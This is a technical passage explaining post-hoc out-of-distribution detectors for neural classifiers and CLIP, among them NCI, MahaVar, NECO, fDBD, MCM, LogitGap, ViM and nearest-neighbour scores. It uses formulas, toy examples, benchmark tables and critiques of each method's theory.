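The theorem covers only training features, but a detector must score new inputs. Liu and Qin hypothesise that ID test features follow the same trend, since they come from the same distribution as the training data. They also expect OOD features to lie further from the weight vectors, because training never pushed those features toward them. Neither hypothesis follows from the theorem. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not carry over to the test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

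However, a detector only needs ID features to lie closer to the weight vectors than OOD features do. Liu and Qin tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD images. Throughout training, the average cosine between h − μ_G and the predicted class's weight vector was higher for ID images than for OOD images. At epoch 50, NCI already had an AUROC of 94.44%, against 91.27% for MSP. This supports both hypotheses for one network and one far-OOD dataset.

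### The NCI score

The main part of the detector is the proximity score

pScore = cos(w_ŷ, h − μ_G) · ‖w_ŷ‖,

where ŷ is the predicted class. Writing out the cosine gives w_ŷ·(h − μ_G) / ‖h − μ_G‖. The numerator is the class term at h minus the same class's logit at the global mean, because the bias cancels. So pScore measures how much the predicted class's logit rises between the global mean and the feature, per unit of distance.

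The factor ‖w_ŷ‖ makes no difference after complete collapse, when all weight vectors are equally long. Before that, it gives a higher score to classes with longer weight vectors. These classes tend to have larger decision regions and more spread-out features. With a threshold on pScore, the accepted features form a cone around each weight vector, with its tip at the global mean. The cone is wider for classes with longer weight vectors.

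The full score adds the L1 length of the feature:

NCI = pScore + α‖h‖₁.

In the three-class example, let the weight vectors have length 1, so that λ = 2 for every class, and choose biases that make every logit zero at the global mean. The table uses α = 0.01 and compares four inputs that the network labels "cat". The last column is the distance from h − μ_G to 2w_cat, the point where the training cats would lie under collapse.

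| Input | h | h − μ_G | Cosine of h and w_cat | pScore | ‖h‖₁ | NCI | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 3.5) | (2, 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.970 | 8.5 | 1.055 | 0.50 |
| Cat with a long feature | (7, 3.4) | (4, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.995 | 10.4 | 1.099 | 2.04 |
| OOD, between cat and horse | (3.8, 2.4) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.85 | 0.800 | 6.2 | 0.862 | 1.34 |
| OOD, near the global mean | (3.5, 3.1) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.981 | 6.6 | 1.047 | 1.50 |

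The first and third rows show why centring matters. Without it, the OOD image between cat and horse has a higher cosine (0.85) than the first cat (0.82), because the global mean adds the same large vector to every feature and hides the difference in direction. After centring, the OOD image's cosine is 0.80 and the cat's is 0.97.

The second row shows the problem with Euclidean distance, where this cat's feature points almost exactly along the weight vector but is further from the expected point than either OOD feature. Computing the distance requires the scale factor λ, and a single value of λ fits a class well only if the class's features have nearly the same length. Liu and Qin argue that estimates of λ are imprecise in networks whose training stopped before collapse.

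Their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K agree. Average AUROC over five OOD test sets was 75.2% for the Euclidean distance, 83.3% for the centred cosine and 84.4% for pScore. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, the Euclidean distance reached 54.7%, close to chance.

The OOD image in the fourth row gets a higher pScore than the first cat. A feature very near the global mean can still point towards a class, and pScore does not measure how far it has moved in that direction. The OOD image's feature is shorter than the cat's, so adding the length term puts the two in the right order.

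### Does collapse explain the length term?

Liu and Qin argue that collapse also explains why ID features are long, because class means must be far enough from the origin to be spread out. They offer this as an alternative to Park and colleagues' explanation, which treats length as a form of confidence.

The argument has a gap. Neural collapse makes the class means equally distant from the global mean, not from the origin, and it doesn't determine that distance. ResNet features have no negative entries, so the L1 norm of a feature vector is the sum of its entries. The average L1 norm of the training features therefore equals the L1 norm of the global mean, however widely the classes spread around it.

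In the example, the class means have L1 lengths of 8 for cat, 6.73 for dog and 3.27 for horse, which average 6, the L1 length of the global mean. A horse exactly at its class mean would have an NCI score of 1.033, lower than that of the OOD image in the last row. The length term can therefore introduce errors as well as fix them. It helps if OOD features have smaller entries overall, which neural collapse doesn't predict.

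On the ImageNet ResNet-50, combining L1 length with pScore gave an average AUROC of 88.6%, compared with 78.9% for length alone and 84.4% for pScore alone. Liu and Qin attribute this gain to weak clustering. Papyan and colleagues found that ResNet features were less tightly clustered on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which makes direction less informative, so adding length helps more. On SSB-hard, pScore alone had an AUROC of 66.8%, below the 72.1% for MSP, and adding length raised it to 73.9%.

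Adding the length term made almost no difference on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with 90.47% before and 90.46% after. The term can also help scores other than NCI. On the ImageNet network, adding L1 length to a nearest-neighbour score raised AUROC from 82.4% to 86.4%.

### Results for NCI

Setting α requires some OOD inputs. Liu and Qin used images of random Gaussian noise and tried four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. They selected 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 0.001 for the ImageNet networks. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, values between 0.0006 and 0.0014 gave nearly the same AUROC.

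They compared NCI with thirteen other post-hoc detectors on the two ResNets and with four of the strongest on two transformers. They also tested two DenseNets. The table gives average AUROCs for NCI and three others. KNN is a nearest-neighbour score, ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature outside the main directions of the training data, and Scale rescales the feature before computing the energy score.

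| Network and training set | KNN | ViM | Scale | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.18 | 91.88 | 86.01 | 90.46 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 82.55 | 84.44 | 90.28 | 88.56 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | 91.44 | 93.31 | 94.09 | 93.64 |
| SwinV2, ImageNet-1K | 75.88 | 75.76 | 76.71 | 80.97 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.63 | 92.17 | 93.62 | 94.49 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.63 | 77.60 | 80.08 | 83.26 |

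NCI had the highest average over the six rows, at 88.57% compared with 86.8% for Scale, because it avoided the large drops that the other methods had on some networks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet it came third, behind KNN and ViM and only 0.6 points ahead of MSP. It also came third on the ImageNet ResNet-50, behind Scale and ASH, a related method that removes small feature entries before rescaling. Scale was also slightly better than NCI on the ViT.

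NCI can still perform poorly on near-OOD inputs. When the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, NCI had an AUROC of 69.8% and an FPR95 of 85.0%, compared with 74.1% and 65.6% for MSP.

The score takes little compute because it needs only one weight vector and the global mean. On ImageNet, Liu and Qin measured 6.84 milliseconds per image for NCI, 6.85 for MSP and 9.55 for ViM, including the network's running time.

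Donghwan Kim and Hyunsoo Yoon later re-ran NCI in *MahaVar*. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, they obtained a similar AUROC of 88.17%, slightly higher than the 87.05% for Mahalanobis++. On two transformers trained differently from those above, NCI scored clearly lower than Mahalanobis++, with 84.44% against 88.29% on a Swin-B and 82.91% against 87.90% on a ViT-B.

### MahaVar and the distances to all classes

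NCI and Mahalanobis++ each compare an input with a single class. Kim and Yoon observed that the distances to the other classes also carry information. When they sorted an ID image's Mahalanobis distances from smallest to largest, the first was much smaller than the rest, which were all similar. For OOD images, the first distance stood out less. They measure how much it stands out with the variance of the squared distances across classes.

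Under neural collapse, an ID input's squared distances to the class means should have a high variance. In the three-class example, a training cat's feature lies on the cat mean, so its squared Euclidean distance is 0 to that mean and 12 to each of the other two. These distances have a mean of 8 and a variance of 32. An OOD feature at the global mean has a squared distance of 4 to all three class means, so its variance is zero. If every pair of class means is a distance s apart, the variance for a fully collapsed feature is (K − 1)s⁴/K².

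MahaVar adds this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score:

−min_k D_k² + α Var_k(D_k²),

where the distances D_k use features divided by their length.

To see what the variance adds, suppose the centred feature v has length 1, the centred class means m_k form the collapsed arrangement with length R, and the distances are Euclidean. The squared distance to class k is then 1 + R² − 2v·m_k. Only the last term varies between classes, and the symmetry of the arrangement gives

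Var_k = 4R²ρ/(K − 1), where ρ = ‖Pv‖².

P projects onto the subspace spanned by the centred class means, so ρ is the share of the feature's squared length inside that subspace. Suppose the three-class features have a third entry in which the class means don't differ. A feature with v = (1, 0, 0) has ρ = 1, while one with v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) has ρ = 0.36, so its variance is about a third as large.

A feature halfway between the cat and dog directions also has ρ = 1. The variance therefore can't show that an input falls between classes, so the score must also include the distance to the nearest class. On ImageNet, the variance alone had an average AUROC of only 59.91%.

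Kim and Yoon prove that ID inputs have a higher variance than OOD inputs if three conditions hold. The class means must form the collapsed arrangement, every ID feature, including those of test images, must lie within a fixed distance of its class mean, and the OOD feature must be nearly at right angles to every class mean. With a thousand classes, the OOD feature must be within about 1.8 degrees of a right angle even if collapse is perfect. They show that the nearest-class distance already ranks such inputs correctly, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases where the variance would be needed.

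A second result drops the restriction on OOD features but assumes that ID features lie entirely inside the class-mean subspace, which Kim and Yoon call an idealised limit. In practice, they found a weaker but still useful pattern, with the average ρ higher for ID than for OOD inputs in all 22 combinations of network and OOD dataset where the features had at least as many entries as there were classes.

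The detector improved on Mahalanobis++ on all three ImageNet networks. The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, averaged over five OOD test sets.

| Network | Feature entries | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 87.05 / 45.11 | 88.24 / 41.27 |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 88.29 / 48.26 | 89.49 / 44.50 |
| ViT-B | 768 | 87.90 / 48.90 | 88.20 / 48.45 |

The gain was smallest on the ViT-B, whose feature vectors have too few entries for a thousand class means to form the collapsed arrangement. This fits the theory, but three networks are limited evidence. Distances to the farther classes also mattered. On the ResNet-50, computing the variance over only the 100 nearest classes, or using the gap between the distances to the two nearest, gave no improvement.

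With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MahaVar raised AUROC from 82.75% to 83.80%, the highest in the main comparison. With CIFAR-10, average AUROC rose from 90.80% to 91.12%, but on SVHN, AUROC fell from 90.24% to 85.18% and FPR95 rose from 60.15% to 83.94%.

Kim and Yoon chose α using real OOD images. For ImageNet these came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test sets. They also tried dividing the variance by the nearest-class distance, which needs no α. On the ResNet-50 this worked slightly better on average, with an AUROC of 88.40% and an FPR95 of 39.96%.

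The theory behind MahaVar centres features before dividing them by their length, but the detector doesn't centre them. On the ResNet-50, centring lowered MahaVar's AUROC from 88.24% to 85.31% and that of Mahalanobis++ from 87.05% to 78.70%. It made almost no difference on the transformers, whose global means are much closer to the origin. One possible reason for the drop is that dividing a centred feature by its length hides how close it was to the global mean, as in the fourth row of the NCI example.

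### NECO and the class-mean subspace

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, measure the share of a feature inside a subspace directly. Their score is

NECO = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖,

where P now projects onto the directions in which the training features vary most. After collapse, these are the directions that separate the class means. For transformers, they multiply the ratio by the maximum logit.

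The score relies on OOD features being at right angles to the ID class means. Ben Ammar and colleagues observed this tendency during training on CIFAR-10, but they measured it for the average OOD feature. They acknowledge that their theorem also shows only that the average OOD feature has a score of zero. Individual OOD features can still have high scores. For example, if the class means lie in the plane of the first two entries, the OOD features (2, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 1) each have a score of 0.89, even though their average, (0, 0, 1), is at right angles to that plane.

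On an ImageNet ViT, the combined score had an average FPR95 of 27.51%, compared with 33.13% for the maximum logit. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO had a higher AUROC than MSP when the OOD images came from SVHN (88.57% vs. 77.30%), but a lower one when they came from CIFAR-10 (70.26% vs. 75.35%). Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), whose method *BootOOD* requires retraining, suggest that near-OOD images may be harder to detect because their features may lie between the directions of the ID classes instead of at right angles to them.

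## Scores built from differences between logits

Two softmax probabilities for the same image share a denominator, so taking their ratio removes it. For classes i and j,

log(p_i / p_j) = (z_i − LSE(z)) − (z_j − LSE(z)) = z_i − z_j.

In the toy classifier with logits (5, 2, 1) for cat, dog and horse, the log ratio of cat to dog is 3. If we add a fourth class, fox, with a logit of 6, the cat probability falls from 0.936 to 0.264, but the log ratio of cat to dog is still 3.

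MSP also depends only on differences. In terms of the gaps between the top logit and the others, g_j = z_max − z_j, it is

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_j)),

where the sum runs over every class except the predicted one. Gaps of 3 and 4 give 1/(1 + 0.050 + 0.018), or 0.936. Once the gaps are large, the exponentials are tiny and MSP hardly changes. With ten classes, nine gaps of 10 give an MSP of 0.9996. Nine gaps of 20 give 0.99999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1.

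This flattening doesn't change the order of the scores until rounding sets in, so until then it can't lower AUROC. The bigger problem is that the exponential makes MSP depend mostly on the classes with the smallest gaps. Suppose one image has a gap of 3 to one class and gaps of 12 to eight others, while another image has nine gaps of 5.2. Both have an MSP of 0.953, but a score that averages the gaps can tell them apart, because it gives 11 for the first and 5.2 for the second. The first could be a cat that looks a little like a dog and like nothing else, while the second resembles all the other classes about equally.

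### Distance to the decision boundaries

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, convert the differences between logits into distances. Their method, fDBD, measures how far a feature would have to move to change the classifier's prediction.

The logits of the predicted class ŷ and another class k are equal along a flat boundary in feature space. The shortest path from h to this boundary runs in the direction opposite to w_ŷ − w_k. Each unit of movement along it reduces the gap by ‖w_ŷ − w_k‖, so the gap reaches zero after a distance of

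D_k = (z_ŷ − z_k) / ‖w_ŷ − w_k‖.

D_k is a lower bound on the distance to the region where the classifier predicts k, because some other class may have the highest logit at the point where ŷ and k tie. For the nearest boundary, it is exact. Liu and Qin compared D_k with an iterative search for the smallest change that produces class k, and the results differed by less than 1.5%. The search took 992 milliseconds per image for each class.

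The fDBD score averages these distances and divides by the feature's distance from the global mean:

fDBD = (1/(K − 1)) Σ D_k / ‖h − μ_G‖.

The three-class arrangement used for neural collapse gives a two-dimensional example. The global mean is (3, 3), and every logit is zero there. The weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so any two are 1.73 apart. The classifier labels both of these inputs "cat".

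| | Cat | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature h | (5, 3.5) | (5.4, 1.2) |
| Logits for cat, dog, horse | 2.00, −0.57, −1.43 | 2.40, −2.76, 0.36 |
| Distance to dog boundary | 1.48 | 2.98 |
| Distance to horse boundary | 1.98 | 1.18 |
| Average distance | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Distance from global mean | 2.06 | 3.00 |
| fDBD | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The OOD feature points in a direction between cat and horse, but it is so far from the global mean that its average distance to the decision boundaries is larger than the cat feature's. Dividing each average by the feature's distance from the global mean corrects this and gives the cat feature the larger value.

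The division is needed because boundary distances grow with distance from the mean. If all classes have about the same logit at μ_G, moving a feature twice as far from μ_G in the same direction doubles every D_k. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the distance from the mean alone was close to chance as a score, with an average AUROC of 52% over four OOD test sets. But dividing by it raised the AUROC of the average boundary distance from 86.5% to 89.3%, and on textures from 86.8% to 92.1%.

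Under complete neural collapse, fDBD ranks inputs exactly as NCI's proximity score does. The weight vectors then sum to zero and are all equally far apart. If the logits are also equal at the global mean, the formula reduces to

fDBD = √(K / (2(K − 1))) · cos(w_ŷ, h − μ_G).

For the cat in the table, this is 0.87 × 0.97 = 0.84. The two scores can differ in real networks, where the weight vectors are less evenly spaced.

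Liu and Qin also give a theoretical argument. They model each class as a Gaussian cluster with the same spread σ in every direction and assume that the class means are evenly spread. They prove that, among features equally far from the global mean, those within 2σ of a class mean are on average further from the nearest boundary than other features. They treat the features within 2σ as ID and the rest as OOD. But a Gaussian feature with 512 entries typically lies about 22.6σ from its class mean, so almost no ID features would fall within 2σ. This makes the experiments better evidence for the method than the proof.

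The table gives FPR95, then AUROC, averaged over four OOD test sets, and the time per image on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Milliseconds | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.78 / 90.14 | 0.53 | 66.95 / 81.99 |
| Energy | 44.88 / 91.83 | 0.53 | 58.41 / 86.17 |
| KNN | 33.66 / 94.15 | 1.95 | 53.97 / 85.01 |
| ViM | 32.24 / 94.05 | 0.70 | 62.91 / 85.93 |
| fDBD | 31.09 / 94.20 | 0.53 | 51.19 / 89.26 |

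fDBD had the best averages on both networks and added no measurable time on CIFAR-10. The classifier has already computed the logits, and the user can compute the distances between weight vectors in advance. That leaves K − 1 divisions and one distance to the global mean. The method also has no settings to tune.

fDBD's lead over KNN and ViM on CIFAR-10 was tiny, and KNN did slightly better on a DenseNet, with an AUROC of 96.55% against fDBD's 96.19%. fDBD's lead over energy on ImageNet disappeared when both scores used features rescaled by Scale, with an FPR95 of 20.85% for fDBD and 20.02% for energy. The CIFAR-10 tests used house numbers, scenes and textures as OOD images, so they don't measure how well fDBD detects near-OOD images.

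*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) builds on fDBD by constructing altered versions of the input that cross into another class and measuring their distance from the original in either input space or feature space. In the last feature layer, the fDBD formula gives a distance within 1.5% of the one found by search, so a more exact distance there is unlikely to improve detection much.

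### Matching images to class descriptions

CLIP compares images with text and has no last layer trained for a fixed list of classes. The user writes a description of each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat". A text encoder turns each description into a vector, and an image encoder does the same for the image. The class term is s_k, the cosine between the image vector and the vector for the description of class k.

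Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, apply a softmax to these cosines and use the largest probability as the score:

MCM = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

Maximum concept matching (MCM) sets the temperature τ to 1 and needs no training images from the task. An image counts as OOD if it fits none of the listed classes, even if CLIP saw many similar images in training.

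The softmax greatly improved detection on ImageNet-1K. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, the largest cosine alone had an average FPR95 of 69.08% and an AUROC of 83.59%, compared with 42.74% and 90.77% for MCM. On easier tasks, such as recognising car models or pet breeds, both scores had an FPR95 below 2%.

This seems to contradict the argument for energy scores, that the softmax discards useful information. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models are trained. Cross-entropy penalises a classifier for giving several classes similar logits, so the top logit already stands out and a softmax makes the classifier overconfident. CLIP learns by matching images with their captions, so an image's cosine similarities to different class descriptions are close together. They argue that the softmax magnifies the best match's small lead.

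With an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features, energy had an FPR95 of 35.92% and MSP had 59.89%. The features came from the same image encoder, so the logits matter as well as the features.

However, "magnifies" is a misleading description of what happens at τ = 1. With 100 classes, a uniform output gives each class 0.010, and the detection threshold in one of their tests was only about 0.011. When the cosines are this close together, LSE(s) is almost exactly their average s̄ plus log K, so

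log MCM ≈ s_max − s̄ − log K.

MCM therefore ranks images by how far their highest cosine similarity exceeds their average. This also explains why raising τ to 10 made little difference in the test.

Measurements by Liang and colleagues show why subtracting the average helps. The cosines in the table are their average logits for CLIP divided by the model's scale factor of about 100.

| Images | Best cosine | Average of the others | Difference |
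|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.135 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.265 | 0.179 | 0.086 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.267 | 0.179 | 0.088 |
| Textures | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.098 |

Texture images match every description relatively well, so their best cosine is only 0.021 below the ID average. The best cosine's lead over the others is 0.037 below the average lead for ID images. In tests by Ming and colleagues, the softmax lowered FPR95 on textures from 86.61% to 57.77%.

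They also prove that the softmax can't increase the false positive rate if the temperature exceeds a certain bound, which they estimate at 0.65 for one ImageNet-100 test. That estimate is fragile because it depends on a threshold of 0.011 read from a plot. A threshold of 0.0105 would raise the bound to about 1.25, above the temperature they used.

The user chooses the labels and so controls the normalising term. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog detector that mistakes a butterfly for a Papillon, a breed with butterfly-shaped ears. Adding "butterfly" to the labels leaves the image's cosine to "Papillon" unchanged but lowers the probability of "Papillon". The score is still the highest probability among the dog labels, so it falls too.

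In the ImageNet test, the extra labels raised AUROC for separating dogs from other objects from 83.6% to 98.5%, even though the test images belonged to classes on neither list. For people, AUROC stayed near chance, at 51.0% without the extra labels and 49.0% with them. ImageNet has only three classes of people (baseball player, groom and scuba diver), so the listed labels gave little information about the ones left out.

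Ge and colleagues also tried the highest logit among the non-dog labels minus the highest among the dog labels, which removes the normalising term. On the same unlisted classes, this difference reached 99.0% for dogs and 69.7% for people. For cars it reached 93.6%, worse than the softmax version's 98.4%.

### LogitGap

LogitGap, the score that Liang and colleagues propose, averages the gaps between the top logit and its closest rivals. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z′₁, z′₂ and so on, it is

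LogitGap = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (z′₁ − z′_j), with j running from 2 to N.

If N = K, the score uses every logit and equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the top logit and the average logit. In a classifier whose average logit hardly varied from input to input, it would rank inputs in almost the same order as the maximum logit. In CLIP, it would rank them in almost the same order as MCM.

The paper motivates LogitGap with two sets of three logits that have the same MSP. It describes the second set as a much more confident prediction and argues that the softmax hides this difference. However, recomputing the scores gives nearly the same LogitGap for both sets.

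| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808 | 0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976 |
| MSP | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| LogitGap, N = 3 | 1.540 | 1.543 |
| LogitGap, N = 2 | 1.540 | 1.476 |
| Maximum logit | 0.560 | 0.978 |
| Normalising term, LSE(z) | 0.916 | 1.335 |

Adding 0.42 to each logit of the first input gives about (0.98, −0.56, −0.56), which is close to the second. The inputs differ mainly by a constant shift, and that shift cancels in every score built from differences. With N = 2, LogitGap even scores the first input as more familiar. The example therefore supports the maximum logit or energy. The earlier pair with average gaps of 11 and 5.2 would have supported LogitGap.

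A theorem in the paper states that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if MCM's temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). That threshold is 1,998 for ImageNet-1K, while MCM normally uses a temperature of 1. At such high temperatures, MCM ranks inputs almost exactly by the average gap, so the theorem can't explain a clear advantage for LogitGap.

The advantage on CLIP comes mostly from the choice of N. Liang and colleagues observed that the lowest logits are similar for ID and OOD images, so including them mainly adds noise. On three difficult OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, average FPR95 was 82.5% when N was very small, 74.9% when N was about 95, and 78.9% with nearly all the logits. MCM had 78.8%, as the approximation above predicts. Using only the two highest probabilities was much worse, at 89.8%, probably because many ID images have a second class with a probability close to the highest.

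For ImageNet, the simple rule sets N to 20% of the number of classes. An adaptive version, LogitGap*, uses 100 ID images and makes artificial OOD features by blending pairs of ID features and adding noise. It picks the N for which the average of the second through N-th largest logits is most clearly higher for the artificial features than for the ID features. This gave N = 88 for ImageNet-1K. Using real OOD images instead gave values between 90 and 110 and almost the same detection results.

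The table gives average FPR95, then AUROC. The first column of scores is MCM for CLIP and MSP for the ResNets.

| Model, ID data and OOD sets | MCM or MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet-1K, difficult sets | 78.83 / 77.15 | 77.47 / 76.96 | 81.61 / 74.80 | 75.18 / 79.23 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | 43.67 / 90.74 | 64.86 / 83.75 | 77.39 / 79.69 | 43.41 / 90.76 |
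| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 37.17 / 89.83 | 48.23 / 89.90 | 48.25 / 90.00 | 34.91 / 90.62 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 49.06 / 84.62 | 50.05 / 84.33 | 50.46 / 84.03 | 47.60 / 84.65 |

LogitGap had the best averages in every row, but its lead over MCM on far-OOD images was negligible. LogitGap* widened that lead, with an FPR95 of 41.09%. The size of the improvement also depended on the image encoder. On the difficult sets, FPR95 fell from 70.59% to 64.56% with CLIP's larger ViT-L/14, but only from 83.77% to 83.45% with its ResNet-50.

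On the difficult sets, MCM and the maximum logit were practically tied, so the large benefit that Ming and colleagues found from the softmax doesn't extend to every kind of OOD image.

On the ordinary classifiers, LogitGap improved only slightly on MSP, lowering FPR95 by about two points on CIFAR-10 and one and a half on ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as training data, LogitGap had an AUROC of 80.28%, compared with 80.14% for the maximum logit and 78.60% for MSP.

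The CIFAR-10 logits show why subtracting the other classes' logits from the maximum can still help with an ordinary classifier. The average logit was slightly lower for CIFAR-10 images (about 0.8) than for CIFAR-100 images (1.1), so the subtraction increased the difference between the two groups, from 1.33 for the maximum logit to 1.85 for the average gap.

The best number of rivals to include is less clear. Liu and Qin found that fDBD improved on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as they averaged over more boundaries, up to all of them. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, found a slight advantage from leaving some out when they applied fDBD to a language model. They treated each choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) as a classification and used low scores to flag wrong answers. On commonsense questions, AUROC was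 68.6% with one rival token, 69.2% with the 1,000 most likely and 68.2% with the whole vocabulary.

### Clusters and boundaries

All of these scores can work even if a class's features are widely scattered instead of forming a single round cluster. LogitGap and fDBD require ID features to lie well inside their class's region, away from most boundaries, and OOD features to lie closer to those boundaries. MCM requires ID images to match one description clearly better than the average description.

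The weakness is that a region can extend far beyond the training data. In the one-dimensional example with class means of 2 and −2, the gap between the logits is 40 for the distant feature at 10 and 8 for a feature on the mean at 2, so LogitGap scores the distant feature as more familiar. fDBD divides each feature's distance from the boundary, 10 and 2, by its distance from the global mean, which gives 1 for both. The distant feature therefore doesn't get a higher score, but fDBD can't reject it either.

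fDBD also assumes that the boundaries pass close to the global mean. If one class has a much higher logit there than the others, features near μ_G that the network assigns to that class can get very high scores, because the division is by a small number.

The same division lets fDBD use some information that the logits lack. Suppose the cat in the two-dimensional example had a third feature entry, with zero weight for every class and a global mean of zero. Changing that entry from 0 to 3 would raise the distance from the global mean from 2.06 to 3.64 without changing the boundary distances, so fDBD would fall from 0.84 to 0.48. This helps detection if ID features rarely vary in that direction, but if they often do, the same change would lower the score of an ID input just as much.

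## Combining logits with feature information they leave out

Some detectors directly measure the information missing from the logits and combine it with a logit score, whereas fDBD recovers some of that information only indirectly.

Apart from the bias, each logit depends only on the feature's projection onto one weight vector, so two very different features can have identical logits.

Suppose the features of the toy cat, dog and horse classifier have a fourth entry, which has zero weight for every class. In the training data this entry has an average size of 1 and always lies between −1.5 and 1.5. One image has the feature (2, 1, 0, 0.8) and another has (2, 1, 0, 3). Both get the logits (5, 2, 1), so MSP, the maximum logit, energy and LogitGap are the same for both images, even though the second image's feature lies far from all the training data.

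### ViM

*ViM* (virtual-logit matching; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns the feature information that the logits leave out into the logit of an extra class for out-of-distribution inputs.

To set up the detector, Wang and colleagues first find the main subspace, the directions along which the training features extend furthest. They shift the origin of the feature space so that the biases disappear, then take the D leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X is a training feature. They use D = 1,000 for networks whose features have more than 1,500 entries and 512 for the rest.

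For a new input, the residual r is the part of the feature outside this subspace. The extra logit is v = α‖r‖, where α is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual length. The extra logit therefore has the same average as the maximum logit. Adding it to the softmax gives the extra class the probability

ViM = exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σ_k exp(z_k)),

and a high value means OOD.

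In the example, let the main subspace consist of the first three entries and let the average maximum logit be 5. The average residual length is 1, so α is 5.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature h | (2, 1, 0, 0.8) | (2, 1, 0, 3) |
| Normalising term, LSE(z) | 5.07 | 5.07 |
| Residual length | 0.8 | 3 |
| Extra logit, v | 4 | 15 |
| ViM | 0.26 | 0.99995 |

The odds of the extra class show what the score measures. Dividing ViM by 1 − ViM cancels the shared denominator and leaves exp(v) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Taking the logarithm gives

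log(ViM / (1 − ViM)) = α‖r‖ − LSE(z).

This preserves the order of the scores, so ViM ranks inputs by the scaled residual minus the normalising term. The difference is −1.07 for the first image and 9.93 for the second. The log density of the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector is similarly the normalising term minus a penalty that doesn't depend on the class. ViM's penalty covers only the directions in which training features vary least.

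The directions in which features vary little aren't always the ones that have no effect on the logits. Even if every direction affects a ViT's logits, its features can still vary very little in some of them. Wang and colleagues compared the residual with an older score based only on the directions that don't affect the logits. On textures, with a ResNet variant called BiT, the residual had an AUROC of 97.66%, compared with 95.50% for the older score.

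The table gives AUROCs for the same network, trained on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-O contains images that its makers selected because they fooled a ResNet.

| OOD test set | Average residual length | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 84.47 | 76.76 | 89.30 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.77 | 80.58 | 91.54 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.59 | 81.57 | 83.87 |
| Textures | 8.16 | 81.09 | 97.66 | 98.92 |
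| Average | | 78.48 | 84.14 | 90.91 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every test set. Its weakest result relative to other methods was on iNaturalist, where residuals were shortest and two detectors without a residual term had higher AUROCs. Telling an unfamiliar plant from a familiar one depends on small differences between classes, and the residual contains no information about which class an image resembles.

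ViM also had the highest average AUROC on the five other ImageNet networks in the paper, but some leads were small. On the transformer DeiT, its average AUROC was 85.25%, compared with 85.03% for the Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR95 on DeiT was 69.95%, worse than MSP's 66.43%.

α gives both terms a similar size, but their influence on the ranking depends on how much each varies. Wang and colleagues multiplied α by a range of factors on two networks and found that the original value worked best overall. Other values improved detection on some OOD sets but worsened it on others.

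### Nearest-neighbour distance

A feature can also lie inside the main subspace and still be far from all the training features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, detect this with KNN, which stores the training features, divides every feature by its length, and computes the distance from the new feature to each stored one. The score is the negative of the k-th smallest distance, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

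KNN doesn't need each class to form one compact cluster. Suppose long-haired and short-haired dogs form two tight clusters of features, with directions 60 degrees apart, and the class mean points midway between them. An OOD feature in the direction of the mean has a cosine of 1 with it, while a typical dog has only 0.87, so a score like CTM wrongly rates the OOD feature as more in-distribution than the dog. KNN ranks them correctly, because the OOD feature is about 0.52 from the nearest dogs, while a typical dog has many neighbours much closer.

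The distance also gives an estimate of density. If k of the n training features lie within a distance r_k, the density there is roughly

k / (c n r_k^(d−1)),

where d is the number of feature entries and c is a constant. The exponent is d − 1 because normalised features lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k gives the best decision under this estimate if OOD features are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense ID regions. Near-OOD inputs may not fit that assumption, since their features can crowd around the edges of ID clusters or fall inside them.

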